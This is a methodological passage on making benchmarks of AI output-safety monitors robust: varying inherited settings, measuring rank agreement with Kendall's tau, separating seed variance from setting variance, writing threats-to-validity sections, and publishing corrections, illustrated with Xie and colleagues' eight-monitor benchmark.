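The team first lists the value and source of every setting it inherited or fixed. The partial list below, for the benchmark of eight monitors, is taken from the appendix by Xie and colleagues.

| Setting | Value | Source given for the value |
|---|---|---|
| Layer read by the box-based method | Close to the final output | The original method |
| Number of clusters, quantitative method | Not stated | None |
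| Temperature | 1 | None |
| Longest program allowed | 200 tokens on open models, 500 on GPT models | None |
| Toxicity score that counts as unsafe | 0.5 | None |
| Model that answers SelfCheckGPT's question | Alpaca | Chosen for budget reasons |

Xie and colleagues say in general terms that they followed existing work, but a reader can't trace most of these values to a particular paper. Writing the list also brings up settings that nobody would think of as part of a monitor, such as the 200-token limit. A program that reaches this limit before it is complete will usually fail its tests and count as unsafe. On the open model, the "unsafe" label may therefore partly reflect length, which would favour a monitor whose score rises with length.

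Few teams can vary every setting. The best ones to vary are those whose meaning changes with the model, such as a layer number, and those that affect some methods but not others. *Evidence Tetris in the Pixelated World of Validity Threats* (2024), a paper on software engineering experiments, recommends first collecting the threats to validity that earlier papers in the same subfield discuss, then using evidence to decide which matter most. For a benchmark that uses jailbreak attacks, the number of attempts and the system message would be among the first settings to vary, based on the evidence in the previous section.

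Next, before seeing any results, the team writes down the values it will try. For the layer, these might be the inherited one and the layers a third and two thirds of the way through the network. Without a fixed list, someone could keep adding layers where one monitor performs badly until it lost its lead.

The team then runs the methods at these values with several seeds (a seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator) and counts how often each method comes first. Settings that belong to a single method can vary independently, so the team can draw one saved result per method at random, rank the results, and repeat. With five methods and ten saved results for each, 50 runs give 100,000 combinations to rank. A shared setting such as temperature must be the same for every method within a draw.

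If method A leads in 70% of the draws, that figure applies only to the chosen ranges of settings and isn't the probability that A is better. Readers need to know the ranges to interpret it.

### How well two rankings agree

Suppose that two settings put five methods in the orders 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Five methods make ten pairs. Methods 1 and 2 swap places, as do 4 and 5, and the other eight pairs keep their order. Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement between rankings, is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the number of pairs:

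τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

Identical orders have a tau of 1 and opposite orders have a tau of −1.

Only the claims about the eight pairs still hold. The team can say that methods 1 and 2 both beat 3, and that 3 beats 4 and 5, but it can't name a winner. The orders 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 also have a tau of 0.6, but method 1 wins in both. A team should therefore list the pairs that swapped as well as report tau.

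With so few methods, agreement of 0.6 can also arise by chance. Of the 120 possible orders of five methods, 14 agree with the first order at least this well, so two unrelated rankings would reach 0.6 or higher about 12% of the time.

Xie and colleagues' published results for CodeLLaMA allow the same calculation for two datasets of programming problems, MBPP and HumanEval. Excluding the Random monitor leaves seven monitors, which make 21 pairs. Only 5 of these pairs have the same order by AUC on both datasets, which gives a tau of −0.52. Maximum and average entropy rank in the bottom two on MBPP, with AUCs of 0.53 and 0.50, and in the top two on HumanEval, with 0.79 and 0.78. Chance probably explains part of this, since the MBPP values are close together and HumanEval has only 164 problems. Still, anyone who used one of these datasets to choose a monitor for code would have chosen badly for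 the other.

### Variation between seeds and between settings

Rerunning a benchmark with new seeds at a single setting provides no information about other settings. The table shows monitor A's lead over monitor B in a hypothetical benchmark, in hundredths of AUC.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Layer 20 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Layer 30 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −3 |

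The standard deviation within each row is 1. The three averages have a variance of 10.3. Seeds account for about 0.3 of that (a variance of 1 divided by three runs), which leaves a variance of 10 between layers, or a standard deviation of about 3.2. A team that used only layer 10 would report a lead of 3 with a standard error of 0.6, and readers would reasonably trust that lead, even though B wins with every seed at layer 30.

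Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured such sources of variation on five tasks, including image classification and two language tasks. They changed one source of randomness at a time, with 200 runs for each. To measure the effect of tuning, they repeated whole hyperparameter searches 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search. Data sampling caused the most variance. The network's random starting weights, which researchers vary most often, generally caused less than half as much, and repeated tuning caused about as much as the starting weights.

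Their tuning result measures the variation that remains after a careful search. Inherited settings may well cause more variation, because nobody has searched for values that suit the new model.

Bouthillier and colleagues also explain why adding seeds stops helping. Runs that share one set of hyperparameters tend to be too high or too low together. If V is the variance of a single run and ρ is the correlation between runs, the variance of the average of k runs is

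V/k + ρV × (k − 1)/k

If runs have a standard deviation of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the standard error of their mean is 0.012 for ten runs and 0.011 for a hundred. For a hundred independent runs, it would be 0.002. After about ten seeds, a team would do better to use its computing time on other settings.

In their experiments, tuning again for each of 100 runs took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for tuning once. As a compromise, they tune once and then vary everything else, including the split of the data. Depending on the task, this was as precise as 2 to 100 fully retuned runs, whereas varying only the starting weights was never more precise than about two such runs. A monitor often has no weights to train, so a team would vary the sampled outputs, the starting points of the clustering and the test prompts. The team can simulate new test prompts by drawing from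 the saved outputs with replacement and recomputing every monitor's AUC on the same draw.

Bouthillier and colleagues judge whether A is better than B by the share of paired runs that A wins. They conclude that A is better if the confidence interval for this share lies entirely above 50% and extends above 75%. In simulations with 50 runs per method, this rule missed about 30% of meaningful improvements, with about 5% false positives. Comparing single runs missed about 75%, with 10% false positives. In the table above, A wins six of nine runs, or 67%, but any sensible confidence interval from three layers would include 50%.

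Bouthillier and colleagues designed the rule for comparing two methods, and they suggest raising the 75% threshold when there are many methods. Eight monitors make 28 pairs, so some pairs could pass at 75% by luck. They also exclude models available only through an API, where researchers can vary only the test data. A team benchmarking monitors can vary more than that, because it still controls the monitors' settings when it doesn't control the model.

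### A cheaper version

Five settings with four values each make 1,024 combinations, before any repeats. Starting from the inherited configuration and changing one setting at a time takes only 16 runs, but it can miss a reversal that requires two changes together, such as a deeper layer and more clusters. Testing random combinations can catch some of those reversals. If ten random combinations all leave the order unchanged, up to 26% of all combinations could still reverse it, at 95% confidence. Thirty such combinations would lower that limit to about 10%.

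A team with compute for only a few extra runs should use them to compare the two best methods under the settings most likely to help the runner-up. If the runner-up wins, the team has to drop or narrow its claim about the original winner. Otherwise, the team has a little reassurance about its ranking.

Other checks need no new runs. Chu and colleagues compared the repositories of 31 safety benchmarks with those of other safety papers, then repeated the tests 31 times, leaving out a different benchmark each time. The benchmarks had significantly more commits (saved changes to the code) every time. Their Pylint scores were significantly better in 23 repetitions, but replies to their users were significantly faster in only 16, so Chu and colleagues advise caution about the replies. A benchmark team can likewise drop each dataset in turn and check whether the same method still leads.

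### What authors write about threats

These results fit naturally in the section on threats to validity, which many authors fill with much vaguer statements. For *Threats to Validity in Software Engineering*, Lago, Runeson and colleagues (2024) read 91 papers that won distinguished-paper awards at a leading software engineering conference between 2014 and 2023. They rated the discussion of threats as in-depth in 20 papers and as shallow in 51, which mostly listed threats common to their type of study. The other 20 did not discuss threats. The four researchers divided the papers among themselves and discussed only borderline cases, so the boundary between shallow and in-depth is approximate.

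Authors seldom cite evidence for the threats to validity they describe. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments*, studied papers on how programmers understand code and found that only 31 of 409 mentions of a threat cited evidence. Authors also confuse types of validity. In the 83 articles reviewed in *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity*, three-fifths of the passages presented as being about construct validity were about something else.

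Reviewers may be partly responsible. Verdecchia, Engström and colleagues (2023), in *Threats to Validity in Software Engineering Research*, report that reviewers enforce standard checklists, and that some ask for a discussion of irrelevant threats or for a checklist that doesn't fit the research method. They base this on their own experience as authors, reviewers and editors, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Robillard (2015) had warned that requiring a threats-to-validity section without thought could lead to boilerplate. According to Lago and colleagues, an earlier survey found no consensus among researchers, including program committee members, on whether internal or external validity matters more.

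*Notes On Writing Effective Empirical Software Engineering Papers* (2025) more usefully recommends stating which threats remain and how likely they are to affect the results. When the threat is the choice of settings, the number of runs in which the ranking reversed is direct evidence of that likelihood.

### A model statement

Lago and colleagues would probably rate Xie and colleagues' threats section as shallow, because it leaves out what the code check found and what happened at other settings. The version below keeps the facts Xie and colleagues state. Everything in italics is invented for illustration.

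> Implementation: We based the monitors and metrics on existing work, and two people verified the code. *Neither had written any of it. They separately read all 14 files that compute scores or metrics and compared them with our written specification and with the released code for SelfCheckGPT. They found 11 errors, 5 of which both found. Three errors affected our results, and the largest moved one AUC from 0.41 to 0.59. We corrected all 11 before the final run. Nobody checked the scripts that assemble the tables.*
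>
> Settings: We followed existing work when configuring the monitors. *The box-based and quantitative methods read the second-to-last layer, as in earlier experiments with image classifiers. On TruthfulQA with Vicuna, we tried four layers, three numbers of clusters and five seeds, which makes 60 runs. Average entropy had the highest AUC in 41 runs, the quantitative method in 15 and the box-based method in 4. The quantitative method won all 15 runs at the last layer and none elsewhere, so we prefer average entropy only to versions that read an earlier layer.* SelfCheckGPT used Alpaca because of our budget, *and we did not try another model.*

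The statement is longer than the original, but a team that followed the review protocol described earlier would already have most of the numbers needed for its first paragraph. The sentences about what nobody checked or tried are probably the most useful to a reader who wants to build on the work.

Some researchers do publish figures of this kind. In *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Jahan, Shah and colleagues (2025) describe how two of them reproduced and repaired faulty programs from Stack Overflow. On the first five programs, their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.615. They held two meetings about the disagreements and reached 0.828 on ten more programs. One of them then reproduced the other 45 while the second checked the work, so the average kappa of 0.854 for those programs doesn't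 come from independent work. Reporting only that "two people verified the programs" would have hidden that the two understood the task differently at first.

### Correcting a published benchmark

Some errors will be found only after publication. The team should keep the faulty release available, with its code, outputs, labels and scores, and give the corrected release a new version number. One workable rule is to go from 1.0 to 2.0 when any score changes and from 1.0 to 1.1 when none does, for example after repairing an installation script. Researchers can then state which version they used, and readers will know not to compare scores from versions 1 and 2.

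The team should check and re-score every method, even if the complaint concerned only one. Otherwise the corrections will favour methods whose inventors watch the results closely. The team can correct an error in a metric by re-scoring the saved outputs, but if an error changed what the models wrote, it has to run them again.

A correction notice should give the old and new figures side by side, along with the pairs of methods that swapped places and the conclusions that no longer hold. It should appear at the top of the code repository, on the results page and with the paper. The team should also write to people who submitted results or used the old figures as a baseline, since they may not check the repository again.

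No well-documented correction of a safety benchmark seems to give scores from before and after. METR's correction to its time horizons, described earlier, comes close, but time horizons measure capability, not safety. The running example may need a small correction, because in the table of combined monitors, the quantitative method's MBPP row appears to repeat the HumanEval results.

| | Quantitative method, as printed | Quantitative method, from the main results | Bagging |
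|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Residual hazard | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Availability cost | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Xie and colleagues write that bagging did better on safety gain, residual hazard and AUC. This matches the main results but not the printed row, where the quantitative method has the lower residual hazard. They probably wrote the text from the correct figures, which is further evidence that someone copied the wrong row. The correction would increase bagging's advantage in AUC from 0.01 to 0.06, but the notice would also have to report that its advantage in availability cost disappears.
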